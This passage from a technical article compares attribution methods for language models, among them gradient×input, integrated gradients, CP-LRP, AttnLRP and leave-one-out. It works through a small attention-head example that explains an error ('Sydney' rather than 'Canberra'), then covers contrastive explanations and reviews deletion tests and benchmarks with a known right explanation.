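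Three of the other methods combine the same two quantities. One is a word's contribution through its value, $V_j = a_j v_j$, shown in the last column of the table. The other is its contribution through its key, $K_j = k_j\,a_j(v_j - y)$, which is 0.32 for "Australia", −0.56 for "capital" and 0 for "city".

- Gradient×input is $V_j + K_j$.
- CP-LRP is $V_j$ alone, because it treats the attention weights as constants.
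- AttnLRP is $\tfrac12 V_j + \tfrac14 K_j$. Relevance passes through one equal split on its way to the values and two on its way to the keys.

Integrated gradients averages the derivatives while all three embeddings grow from zero to their real size. The query stays at 1 throughout.

Leave-one-out deletes a word and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. Without "capital", the weights of "Australia" and "city" become 6/7 and 1/7, and the output rises from 0.7 to 1.43, so "capital" scores −0.73. In general, the score for word $j$ is $a_j(v_j - y)/(1 - a_j)$.

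| Method | Australia | capital | city | Sum of the words | Query at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | – |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| Gradient×input | 0.92 | −0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | −0.66 | 0.80 | 0.70 | fixed |
| CP-LRP | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.38 | −0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
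| Leave-one-out | 0.45 | −0.73 | 0.37 | 0.09 | – |

(The sums come from unrounded scores.)

### Where the 0.7 goes

Only CP-LRP and integrated gradients give the three words scores that add up to exactly 0.7. Attention weights add up to 1 whatever the output is, and the sum of the saliency scores has no particular meaning.

Gradient×input gives the words 0.46 and the query −0.24, for a total of 0.22, while the head's output is 0.70. Ali and colleagues derived the size of this gap. In an attention head, the gradient×input scores add up to the output plus twice the covariance between match scores and values, once through the keys and once through the query. Here the covariance is negative because the word with the highest value, "city", has the lowest match score. It is −0.24, so the total is 0.70 − 0.48 = 0.22. If the head had attended most to the words with the highest values, the total would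 have been more than 0.70.

AttnLRP assigns 0.29 of the logit difference to the words and −0.06 to the query. The remaining 0.47, two thirds of the difference, goes to the hidden bias of the softmax and so does not appear in any score.

The query's share is negative because the query reduces the error. If the query were 0, all three words would get a weight of one third, and the logit difference would be 1.33. The query lowers the difference by 0.63 by directing attention away from "city". Gradient×input and AttnLRP both give the query's share the correct sign but understate its size, and CP-LRP gives the query a share of 0.

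The leave-one-out scores need not add up to 0.7, because each comes from a different prompt. When a word is deleted, the remaining words take over its attention weight, so its score measures its contribution relative to theirs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that LRP and leave-one-out agree exactly in a purely linear network. They also agree here if the attention weights are frozen. Deleting "capital" without redistributing its weight of 0.3 would raise the output by 0.30, which gives a score of −0.30, the same as CP-LRP. Redistributing that weight accounts for the entire difference between −0.30 and the leave-one-out score of −0.73.

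The method of removing a word also affects the scores. Setting its embedding to zero leaves a blank token that still receives some attention, and the scores are then 0.50, −0.55 and 0.40.

### The same signs, a different order

Attention and saliency both rank "capital" second but do not show that it counted against "Sydney". Deleting the two words they rank highest leaves only "city" and raises the logit difference to 4, a much stronger preference for "Sydney". The signed methods all identify "Australia" and "city" as the words that favoured "Sydney". Deleting both lowers the difference to −1, and the model answers "Canberra". Deleting only one does not correct the error.

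Gradient-weighted rollout multiplies each weight by the word's value and discards negative products, which gives 0.60, 0 and 0.40. The 0 for "capital" correctly shows that the word did not cause the error, but hides that it worked against the error.

All five signed methods give each word the same sign, but they differ on which word mattered most. Leave-one-out gives the largest absolute score to "capital", integrated gradients to "city", and the other three to "Australia". "Capital" opposes the error in two ways: its own value is negative, and it draws attention away from the other words, including "city". CP-LRP counts only the first effect and therefore ranks "capital" last. Integrated gradients ranks "city" first because its path starts from a baseline of zero, near which all the match scores are almost equal. "City" therefore has a weight of about a third for part of the path, although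 it has only a tenth in the real prompt.

Even the agreement on signs depends on the invented numbers. Suppose we add 2 to every value, making them 3, 1 and 6. The weights stay the same and the logit difference rises to 2.7. Deleting "capital" still raises the output by 0.73, so its leave-one-out score is still −0.73, and gradient×input gives it −0.26. But AttnLRP now gives it 0.01 and CP-LRP gives it 0.30. Both signs are reasonable, because LRP in effect compares "capital" with a word that contributes nothing, which makes it favour "Sydney", while leave-one-out compares it with the words that would otherwise get its attention, which makes it favour "Canberra". A user who wants to know what to delete from a prompt should therefore be careful with a small positive relevance.

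The example is too simple to show that one method is better than another. Gradient×input does well here, with the right signs and a large score for "capital". But the example has only a single shallow head, so it cannot reproduce the noise that Arras and colleagues saw in gradient×input maps for a full model. It also has no normalization or feed-forward block.

### Why "Sydney", or why "Sydney" rather than "Canberra"?

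So far, we have asked why the model preferred "Sydney" to "Canberra". We could also ask why it wrote "Sydney", which means attributing a single logit. The difference is visible when each word's value is split into an amount for "Sydney" and an amount for "Canberra". In this example, the amounts are 3 and 2 for "Australia", 1 and 2 for "capital", and 5 and 1 for "city", so the differences are still 1, −1 and 4.

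| Explained output | Australia | capital | city | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, "Sydney" | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| CP-LRP, "Canberra" | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| CP-LRP, difference | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Attention, any of the three | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The explanation of "Sydney" alone gives "capital" a positive score, because the word also raises the logit of "Sydney" a little. Only the comparison between the two cities shows that "capital" raises the logit of "Canberra" more. "Australia" accounts for more than two thirds of the logit of "Sydney", but much of that contribution is common to both cities' logits.

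The third row equals the first minus the second. The contrastive scores from gradient×input, integrated gradients and AttnLRP are likewise the difference between two plain scores.

Plain attention does not change, so a contrastive version has to include the values as well as the weights. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) does this with ALTI-Logit, a method that traces the contributions of attention heads to the logits. In one of its examples, the contrastive scores show that GPT-2 Small relied on the subject, "report", to choose the correct verb form. For a single head like the one above, ALTI-Logit would give the same scores as CP-LRP.

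There is also a mathematical reason to distrust explanations of a single logit. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that the gradient of one logit is meaningless on its own, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each gradient arbitrarily without changing the model's predictions. For example, if part of the model added 5 to every logit whenever the prompt contained "capital", that word would dominate the explanation of "Sydney" without making "Sydney" any more likely.

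*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier. A small change to the network adds the same function to every logit, which makes the logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. This alters the heatmaps based on logits, but leaves the probabilities and the heatmaps based on probabilities unchanged. The paper argues that LRP has the same weakness. A logit difference does not, because the added function cancels.

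Explaining the logarithm of the probability also avoids the problem, but it answers a broader question. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_S}{\partial x_j} = \sum_w p_w\left(\frac{\partial y_S}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial y_w}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

where $w$ runs over the vocabulary, $y_w$ and $p_w$ are the logit and the probability of each token, and $S$ stands for "Sydney". This is an average of contrastive gradients, in which probable alternatives count more. If "Canberra" is the only serious rival, the result is close to the contrastive explanation in everything but scale. If the model might also have written "a" or "located", the average includes the reasons for naming a city at all.

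### Yin and Neubig's experiments

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) describes an explanation as an answer to "why P, rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, an alternative that did not happen. People often have a foil in mind without mentioning it, and the explanation may use a different one. Naming the foil removes this ambiguity and shortens the explanation, because it can leave out everything P and Q have in common.

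Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrastive explanation to language models. In their opening example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". In the contrastive explanations, "dog" explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

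They made contrastive versions of saliency, gradient×input and erasure. Their saliency measure adds up the absolute entries of the gradient instead of using its ordinary length. In the worked example, this gives 0.78, 0.81 and 0.43, which puts "capital" ahead of "Australia". Erasure is a form of leave-one-out that sets a word's embedding to zero. They did not test LRP, and they considered attention difficult to make contrastive.

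Their first experiment used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, which is grammatical in one sentence and not in the other. A typical pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Here the decisive evidence is "teenagers". Yin and Neubig chose twelve types of pair and wrote rules to find the decisive word automatically. They then ranked the words by score, took 1 divided by the rank of the decisive word, and averaged the results, so that a method that always ranked it first would get 1. For GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, the averages were:

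| Method | Right predictions, plain | Right, contrastive | Wrong predictions, plain | Wrong, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gradient×input | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Erasure | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Random order | 0.57 | – | 0.50 | – |

The contrastive versions did better on correct predictions, though a random order already scores 0.57 because the sentences are so short. On wrong predictions, only gradient×input improved clearly. There, the contrastive versions increased the number of words one has to check before finding the decisive one, from 1.60 to 1.71 for saliency and from 1.30 to 1.71 for erasure. Yin and Neubig conclude that it is unclear which version is better when the model is wrong.

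This test is also hard to interpret when the model makes an error, because it gives a method a higher score for highlighting the word that a grammarian would use. A model that outputs "herself" after "many teenagers" may not have used "teenagers" at all, in which case a faithful explanation should rank the word low. The test therefore measures plausibility, which is a reasonable substitute for faithfulness only when the model has probably used the right evidence.

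Contrast helped more when the decisive word was further from the prediction. For GPT-2, the correlation between this distance and the improvement ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the method. But there were only twelve types of sentence, with average distances of about one to four tokens. For GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, the correlation was negative for erasure.

In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning read the beginnings of sentences and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Yin and Neubig chose pairs of words that the model easily confuses, and included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Over 4,000 guesses, the students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation. With gradient×input, they were right 64.0 per cent of the time when the explanation was plain and 65.6 per cent when it was contrastive.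 With erasure, the figures were 63.1 and 64.6 per cent. The students also called the contrastive explanations useful more often than the plain ones, especially with erasure (64.9 per cent of the time, up from 46.5).

The results look weaker for cases where GPT-2 was wrong. The students guessed right 48 per cent of the time with no explanation, 50 and 47 per cent with the plain versions, and 52 per cent with either contrastive version. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Contrast helped, but the students could still hardly tell when the model would make a mistake.

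### Choosing the foil

The right foil for "Sydney" seems obvious, but other mistakes have several plausible corrections. Yin and Neubig examined how much the choice of foil matters by computing 800 million contrastive explanations for GPT-2. They paired 80 common words with 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils that led to similar explanations. For "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For "black", the names of other colours formed one group, and words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "Italian" formed another. Why the model wrote "black" rather than "white" is therefore a different question from why it wrote "black" rather than "Asian".

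The same analysis suggests that when GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, names and pronouns of that gender elsewhere in the text had often influenced the choice.

Tan and colleagues tested how much the choice of contrast token, or foil, affects explanations of real failures by trying three alternatives in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten words that pushed most strongly towards the error stayed the same. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the alternatives were all plausible corrections of the same mistake.

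Contrast matters less when a model has few possible answers. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared plain and contrastive explanations of text classifiers. For classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, the correlation between plain and contrastive LRP scores was above 0.99, because evidence for one label is also evidence against the other. When there were five possible medical occupations, the rank correlation was about 0.9 for RoBERTa and 0.75 for GPT-2. It was only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which writes the occupation's name as text instead of choosing from a fixed list.

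Plain and contrastive explanations can correlate highly and still give their highest scores to different words. In one biography of a nurse, the plain explanation scored "worked" highest, while the contrastive one scored "abortion" highest. Eberle and colleagues also found that the two explanations differed more when the classifier was less certain. They conclude that contrast is particularly useful for models that generate text. It may be more useful for errors than for other outputs, because when a model gives the wrong word only a slightly higher probability than another word, there is a strong alternative to compare it with.

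### Which words may receive a score

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that, besides the foil, one has to specify which words can receive a score and what stays fixed. A language model writes one token at a time and takes its own earlier tokens as input, so these can receive a large share of the attribution. Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain the answers of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, to 120 factual questions. The model's own words received 29 per cent of the attribution, and the words of the question received 25 per cent.

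Suppose a model summarizes a document and adds a false detail. If most of the attribution falls on the summary's preceding words, a developer may conclude that the document did not influence the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The preceding words help predict the next one, but the document may have shaped those words and may also have supplied the false detail. To find which part of the document mattered, the developer has to hold the words already written fixed and compare scores only within the document.

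Leaving the generated words out of the explanation does not change the calculation for gradient×input or LRP, because their scores can just be dropped. With integrated gradients, it can also change the document's scores. The generated words keep their real embeddings along the whole path instead of starting at the baseline, so the method averages gradients from different points.

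## Tests that delete the highlighted words

The methods can give different explanations of the same error, so users need evidence to choose between them. Most of the published evidence comes from deletion tests, which remove words in the order of their scores and measure how the output changes. These tests don't require knowing the right explanation beforehand, so researchers can run them on any model and any text.

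### Three ways to measure the effect

Let $y(x)$ be the output for the full prompt, usually the probability or the logit of the model's answer, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing these tokens. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else:

$$\text{comp}_k = y(x) - y(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{suff}_k = y(x) - y(T_k)$$

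A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers usually average over several values of $k$. For example, Liu and colleagues used the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens.

A third measure removes all $N$ tokens one by one and records the output after each step. It does this twice, once starting with the most relevant token and once with the least relevant, and takes the area between the two curves:

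$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N}\Big(y\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}\big) - y\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the prompt after $k$ removals. A random order scores about zero on average.

The single attention head from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose we remove a word by setting its embedding to zero, which leaves a blank token with a value and a match score of 0. The logit difference between "Sydney" and "Canberra" starts at 0.7 and ends at 0 when all three words are blank. In between, it depends on the order of removal:

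| Order given by | Most relevant first, after 1 and 2 removals | Least relevant first, after 1 and 2 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, saliency | 0.20, 1.33 | 0.30, 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Gradient×input, CP-LRP, AttnLRP | 0.20, −0.60 | 1.25, 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30, −0.60 | 1.25, 1.33 | 0.72 |

Gradient×input and both LRP variants get the same result because they rank the words in the same order, and the test ignores the size of the scores. Attention does worse than chance because it ranks "capital" second, and removing "capital" strengthens the preference for "Sydney". Methods with signed scores have a large advantage here because they rank the words that opposed the output last, so removing the least relevant words first raises the output above its starting value.

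Integrated gradients even beats leave-one-out, which ranks the words in the same order as AttnLRP and so also scores 0.60. Leave-one-out measures each word's effect with all the other words present, but most steps of a deletion test remove a word after others are already gone.

### The benchmark behind AttnLRP

AttnLRP owes much of its reputation to a deletion test that Achtibat and colleagues published with the method in 2024. They used Llama-2-7B on 4,000 samples from each of two datasets. For Wikipedia, the model read the first 512 tokens of an article and predicted the next word. For IMDB film reviews, they trained one extra layer on top of the frozen model to classify each review as positive or negative, which it did correctly 93 per cent of the time. They removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero and measured the area between the curves in logits:

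| Method | Wikipedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 9.79 | 1.61 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.05 | 1.23 |
| Gradient×input | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Random order | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | −3.49 | −0.64 |

AttnLRP came first on both datasets, by much more than the standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.05. But relevance propagation methods did not always beat the alternatives. On Wikipedia, gradient-weighted rollout, a hybrid of attention and gradients, did clearly better than CP-LRP, another relevance propagation method, even though rollout discards negative contributions. On IMDB, CP-LRP was slightly ahead.

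Plain attention rollout did worse than a random order on both datasets. Gradient×input was hardly better than random, which fits the noisy maps that Arras and colleagues saw in a full-sized model. Its good performance on a single attention head therefore proves little about how it does on a full-sized model.

Achtibat and colleagues also started from CP-LRP and replaced its rules step by step. Using AttnLRP's rules in the attention blocks raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia, still below gradient-weighted rollout, and from 1.72 to 2.09 on IMDB. Changing the rules in the feed-forward blocks as well raised the scores to 10.93 and 2.50. About half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP therefore comes from the feed-forward blocks, where Achtibat and colleagues had supplied the rule for CP-LRP themselves.

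The inventors of the winning method ran the test, on a model from 2023, but they made some effort to be fair to the other methods. They tuned the settings of SmoothGrad and both forms of rollout on part of the data, while AttnLRP had no settings to tune. They also had to drop Wikipedia samples for which gradient-weighted rollout produced invalid numbers, so that method's average covers a slightly different set of texts.

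The test also measured the logit of one word, not a logit difference, so it counts changes that shift every logit equally. The results do not separate right predictions from wrong ones, so they may not hold for errors.

### Newer comparisons

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, introduced a method of that name (LTP) and compared it with nine others on Llama-3.1-8B. They set embeddings to zero and recorded the probability of the correct next token, once while removing the highest-ranked tokens and once while keeping only those. The difference between the two areas is essentially $\Delta A$ measured in probabilities. The three tasks were completing a factual statement, answering a question about a passage and judging a film review:

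| Method | Facts | Passages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Attention, mean over heads | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient×input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Mean attention beat integrated gradients on all three tasks, although the gap on reviews was small. With Llama-2-7B, mean attention even beat LTP on reviews, by 31.85 to 26.32. But on facts with Mistral-7B, integrated gradients beat mean attention by 28.42 to 23.66. The order of the two therefore depends on the model, so a developer cannot simply adopt the method that won on someone else's benchmark. Each figure comes from a single run, and Jantsch and colleagues kept only the factual statements that the model completed correctly.

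The baselines included no LRP method, but the results may still be informative about AttnLRP. LTP passes the output vector of the target token backwards through the network until every position has a vector to multiply with the embedding. It treats the divisor in each normalization as a constant and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of output to input. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge taking the softmax rule from AttnLRP. With their default settings, half of the signal in an attention head goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, while the two factors in the feed-forward block get half each. The gradient form of AttnLRP that Arras and colleagues derived uses the same rules and fractions. Judging by the formulas, the two methods should give almost the same scores. If so, this is a second deletion test in which AttnLRP's rules did best, run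 by a group that did not invent them but still had an interest in the result.

The fractions in LTP are adjustable, so it can imitate CP-LRP. In a separate analysis of film reviews, the equal split scored 38.26. Sending everything in the attention heads through the values lowered this to 28.37, and making the corresponding change only in the feed-forward blocks lowered it to 26.15. Making both changes reproduces the version of CP-LRP that Achtibat and colleagues tested, and this scored 27.44. These results agree with their finding that both parts of AttnLRP help, although here either change alone removed the whole advantage.

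*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP as a baseline and found that it performed worse than the method the paper introduced. The Stanford researchers were again testing their own method. It learns a score for each internal component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block, from many examples of a task. Each training step picks a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores, and replaces the activations of the others with those from a second prompt that has a different answer. The step then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer as well as possible. After one step, the scores are on average equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, and further training improves them.

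The test works in nearly the same way as the training. It keeps the top $k$ components, swaps the rest, and measures how much of the original logit difference $d$ between the two answers survives:

$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{d_k - d_0}{d_{\text{all}} - d_0}$$

A value of 1 means that the kept components reproduce the full model's preference. On the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a collection of such tests, the method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. An average so far above 1 means that the selected components favour the answer much more strongly than the whole model does, because the selection leaves out the components that opposed it. Arora and colleagues call this a flaw of the measure. When the model makes an error, the components that opposed the wrong answer are part of the explanation.

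This result is only indirect evidence about explanations of a prompt, because the test mainly ranks parts of the model and does not delete words. Learning scores for the Sydney error would also require a set of similar prompts, whereas AttnLRP needs only one. In Arora and colleagues' tests, AttnLRP was in the stronger group of methods, whose rankings resembled those of Matryoshka attribution. The weaker gradient methods differed from this group mainly in how they ranked feed-forward blocks.

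### Text with holes in it

As with leave-one-out, the output may change only because a text with missing words is unlike the training data. In a Llama model, setting embeddings to zero also gives later layers a vector that no real word would have produced. The blank position has a query of zero in the first layer, so every head in that layer spreads its attention evenly over the text up to that point. The position then holds an average of the preceding words, which the next normalization scales up to the size of an ordinary hidden state.

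The area between the curves partly corrects for such damage, which is why Achtibat and colleagues chose it. At every step, the inputs behind both curves are missing the same number of tokens, so damage that depends only on this number cancels out, but damage that depends on which tokens are missing does not. For example, removing the last few words before a prediction probably disrupts the sentence whatever they mean, so a method could gain an advantage just by ranking recent words highest. Jantsch and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing tokens only from the passage or review and leaving the rest of the prompt intact. In the Wikipedia test, the article was the whole prompt, so there was no other text to leave intact.

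### How many words are left

Another way to reduce the damage is to use the scores as probabilities. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed keeping each word's embedding with a probability equal to its score, between 0 and 1, and setting it to zero otherwise. Their soft version of sufficiency measures how close the model's next-word probabilities stay to the original ones. Their soft version of comprehensiveness removes each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how far the next-word probabilities move.

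Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious bias in these measures. A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words, which makes the prediction more similar to the original one. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores therefore appeared better than integrated gradients, an established method, with a soft sufficiency of 0.132 compared to 0.089.

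Their correction raises all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a common power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ words equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The ranking of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

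They used this measure to test their own method, Grad-ELLM, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. Grad-ELLM is related to gradient-weighted rollout. In each layer, it multiplies a token's weight and value vector by the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention output, and discards negative results. For the weights, it uses the match scores between query and keys, rescaled to between 0 and 1, instead of the softmax weights, which often concentrate on a few tokens. The baselines included attention, several gradient methods and two methods that alter the input or the hidden states, but no form of LRP.

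Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 against 0.887 for the next-best method on the first and 0.520 against 0.517 on the second. Its lead on the first model depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all the scores are several times as large as elsewhere. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM's average falls to 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of last-layer attention. On the second model, random scores reached 0.499, as good as integrated gradients and better than saliency and gradient×input. No method was clearly best on sufficiency.

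In comparisons that controlled for the number of words, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need a lot of context to do the task at all, so that a few important words are useless on their own, or that the methods may rank the top words in the wrong order. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. A wrong ranking would be worse for someone investigating an error, who usually looks only at the few highest scores.

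Huang and Chan also propose a version of their test that keeps the attention weights from the original prompt while removing words. Which LRP variant does better could depend on which version of the test is used. In the single-head example, CP-LRP exactly matched the effect of removing a word when the weights were frozen, but not when they could change.

### Deleting words or replacing them

The result also depends on what replaces a removed word. In the single-head example, if we delete the words and let the remaining words share their attention, instead of leaving blanks, the area for both LRP variants rises from 0.60 to 0.79, and the area for integrated gradients rises from 0.72 to 1.52. The winning margin grows from 0.12 to 0.73, although neither the model nor the explanations have changed.

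Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters in practice. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using attention and gradient scores but no LRP. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, leaving out tokens that give away the answer. From the model's score $s$ for its prediction, they calculated how much of the prediction survived:

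$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

They then did the same with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative method gets about 50 per cent.

In one illustration, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty text scores 0.50. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". If only these two words remain, the score is 0.72. The retention, which is the fraction of the original text's margin over the empty text that remains, is then 0.79. If random words fill the gaps, the score is 0.61 and the retention is 0.39. The win rate falls from 92 to 68 per cent.

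The largest change occurred with Llama-3.2-3B on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement, while gradients had about 83 per cent with both. A researcher would therefore have recommended attention after deleting words but gradients after replacing them. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, the removal method determined whether attention passed the 55 per cent win rate that Basu and Chakraborty require as positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts. On long film reviews, replacement gave higher win rates for most models, probably because deleting four fifths of a review leaves little that resembles a text.

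Replacing each removed word with a special token gave even worse results. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, the win rate of attention fell from about 60 per cent with deletion to 13 per cent. Win rates also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the sentence task, gradient explanations of GPT-2 had a win rate of 15 per cent with one prompt and 69 per cent with another. Many of these predictions were errors, since GPT-2 chose the right answer only about a third of the time with either prompt, but the win rates combine right and wrong answers.

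Comparing with random sets improves on the usual tests. Removing most of a text nearly always changes the output, so a large drop proves little unless random removals cause a smaller one. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50 per cent. A few were close enough to 50 to be chance, but others were far below. Most involved gradients, which often gave their highest scores to function words at the beginning of a sentence.

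Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for at least two ways of removing words and treating any disagreement between them as real uncertainty about the explanation. An alternative is to train the model further on texts with words removed, so that it can handle them. Their objection, that this evaluates a different model from the one in use, is strong if the purpose is to explain the original model's mistake.

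The problem lies in the test, not the methods, so there is no reason to expect LRP to avoid it. Both deletion tests that favoured AttnLRP's rules set embeddings to zero, and neither shows whether the ranking would stay the same if other words replaced the deleted ones.

### Whether the sign is right

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can look good even when an explanation gets the direction of a word's influence wrong. The faithfulness violation test, which Liu and colleagues used to show that raw attention misleads for lack of a sign, can detect this for any method. If $x^*$ is the word with the largest absolute score $w(x^*)$ and $p$ is the model's confidence, a violation occurs if

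$$w(x^*)\cdot\big(p(x) - p(x \setminus x^*)\big) < 0$$

To depend less on any one kind of removal, they averaged over three: deleting the word, replacing it with a mask token, and setting its attention weight to zero.

In two models that answer questions about images, raw attention did at least as well on sufficiency as attention multiplied by its gradient, although the latter had far fewer violations. When explanations were grouped by how often the sign was wrong, the usual measures scored every group nearly the same. Those measures average over many words, which can hide a mistake in the most prominent one.

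Every method they tested had some violations. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4 per cent in one model and 23 per cent in another, and for most methods the rate rose with the number of layers. This suggests that the problem could be worse in large language models, which they did not test. They tested an early form of LRP that scores attention heads, but not CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

They attribute the success of attention multiplied by its gradient to the sign that the gradient supplies. The results only partly support this. On restaurant and business reviews, the full product cut violations from 31 to 2 per cent. Using only the sign of the gradient gave 16 per cent, but using only its absolute size gave 15 per cent, even though such scores are never negative. The size of the gradient must therefore help by changing which word ranks first, so that it is less often a word that opposed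 the prediction.

The test checks only one word per input, which is not enough when some words push the model toward the error and others push it away. In the variant of the single-head example where every value is higher by 2, CP-LRP gives "Australia" the largest score, and deleting it weakens the preference for "Sydney", so the explanation passes. But CP-LRP also gives "capital" a positive score, even though deleting that word makes the error worse.

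## Tests with a known right explanation

Deletion tests alter the prompt, so their results depend on what replaces the deleted words. Researchers can instead leave the prompt unchanged and choose a task where they already know which word determines the right answer. They then check which method gives that word the highest score. Many such tasks come from grammar. For example, the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", and only the word "keys" determines this.

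### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences on this principle. Every sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite number, like "cabinet" in the example, between the subject and the verb, so a method that only highlights the nearest noun will fail. A parser identified the subjects. The GPT-2 and Llama models read only the words before the verb, about 11 tokens on average, while BERT read the whole sentence with the verb masked. All the explanations were contrastive, with the other form of the verb as the foil.

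They used four measures. Suppose a method gives "The" 0.1, "keys" 0.5, "to" 0.2, "the" 0 and "cabinet" −0.4.

- The top-two measure asks whether the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens. Here it is.
- The reciprocal rank, which Yin and Neubig also used, is 1 here because the subject comes first.
- The relevance mass is the subject's share of all positive scores, here 0.5 out of 0.8, or 0.63.
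- The sign measure expects a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative one for every other token. Three of the five tokens meet this expectation, so the result is 0.6.

These are the mean reciprocal ranks. Arras and colleagues call CP-LRP simply LRP, and their gradient method is a form of saliency.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
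|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| CP-LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| Saliency | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

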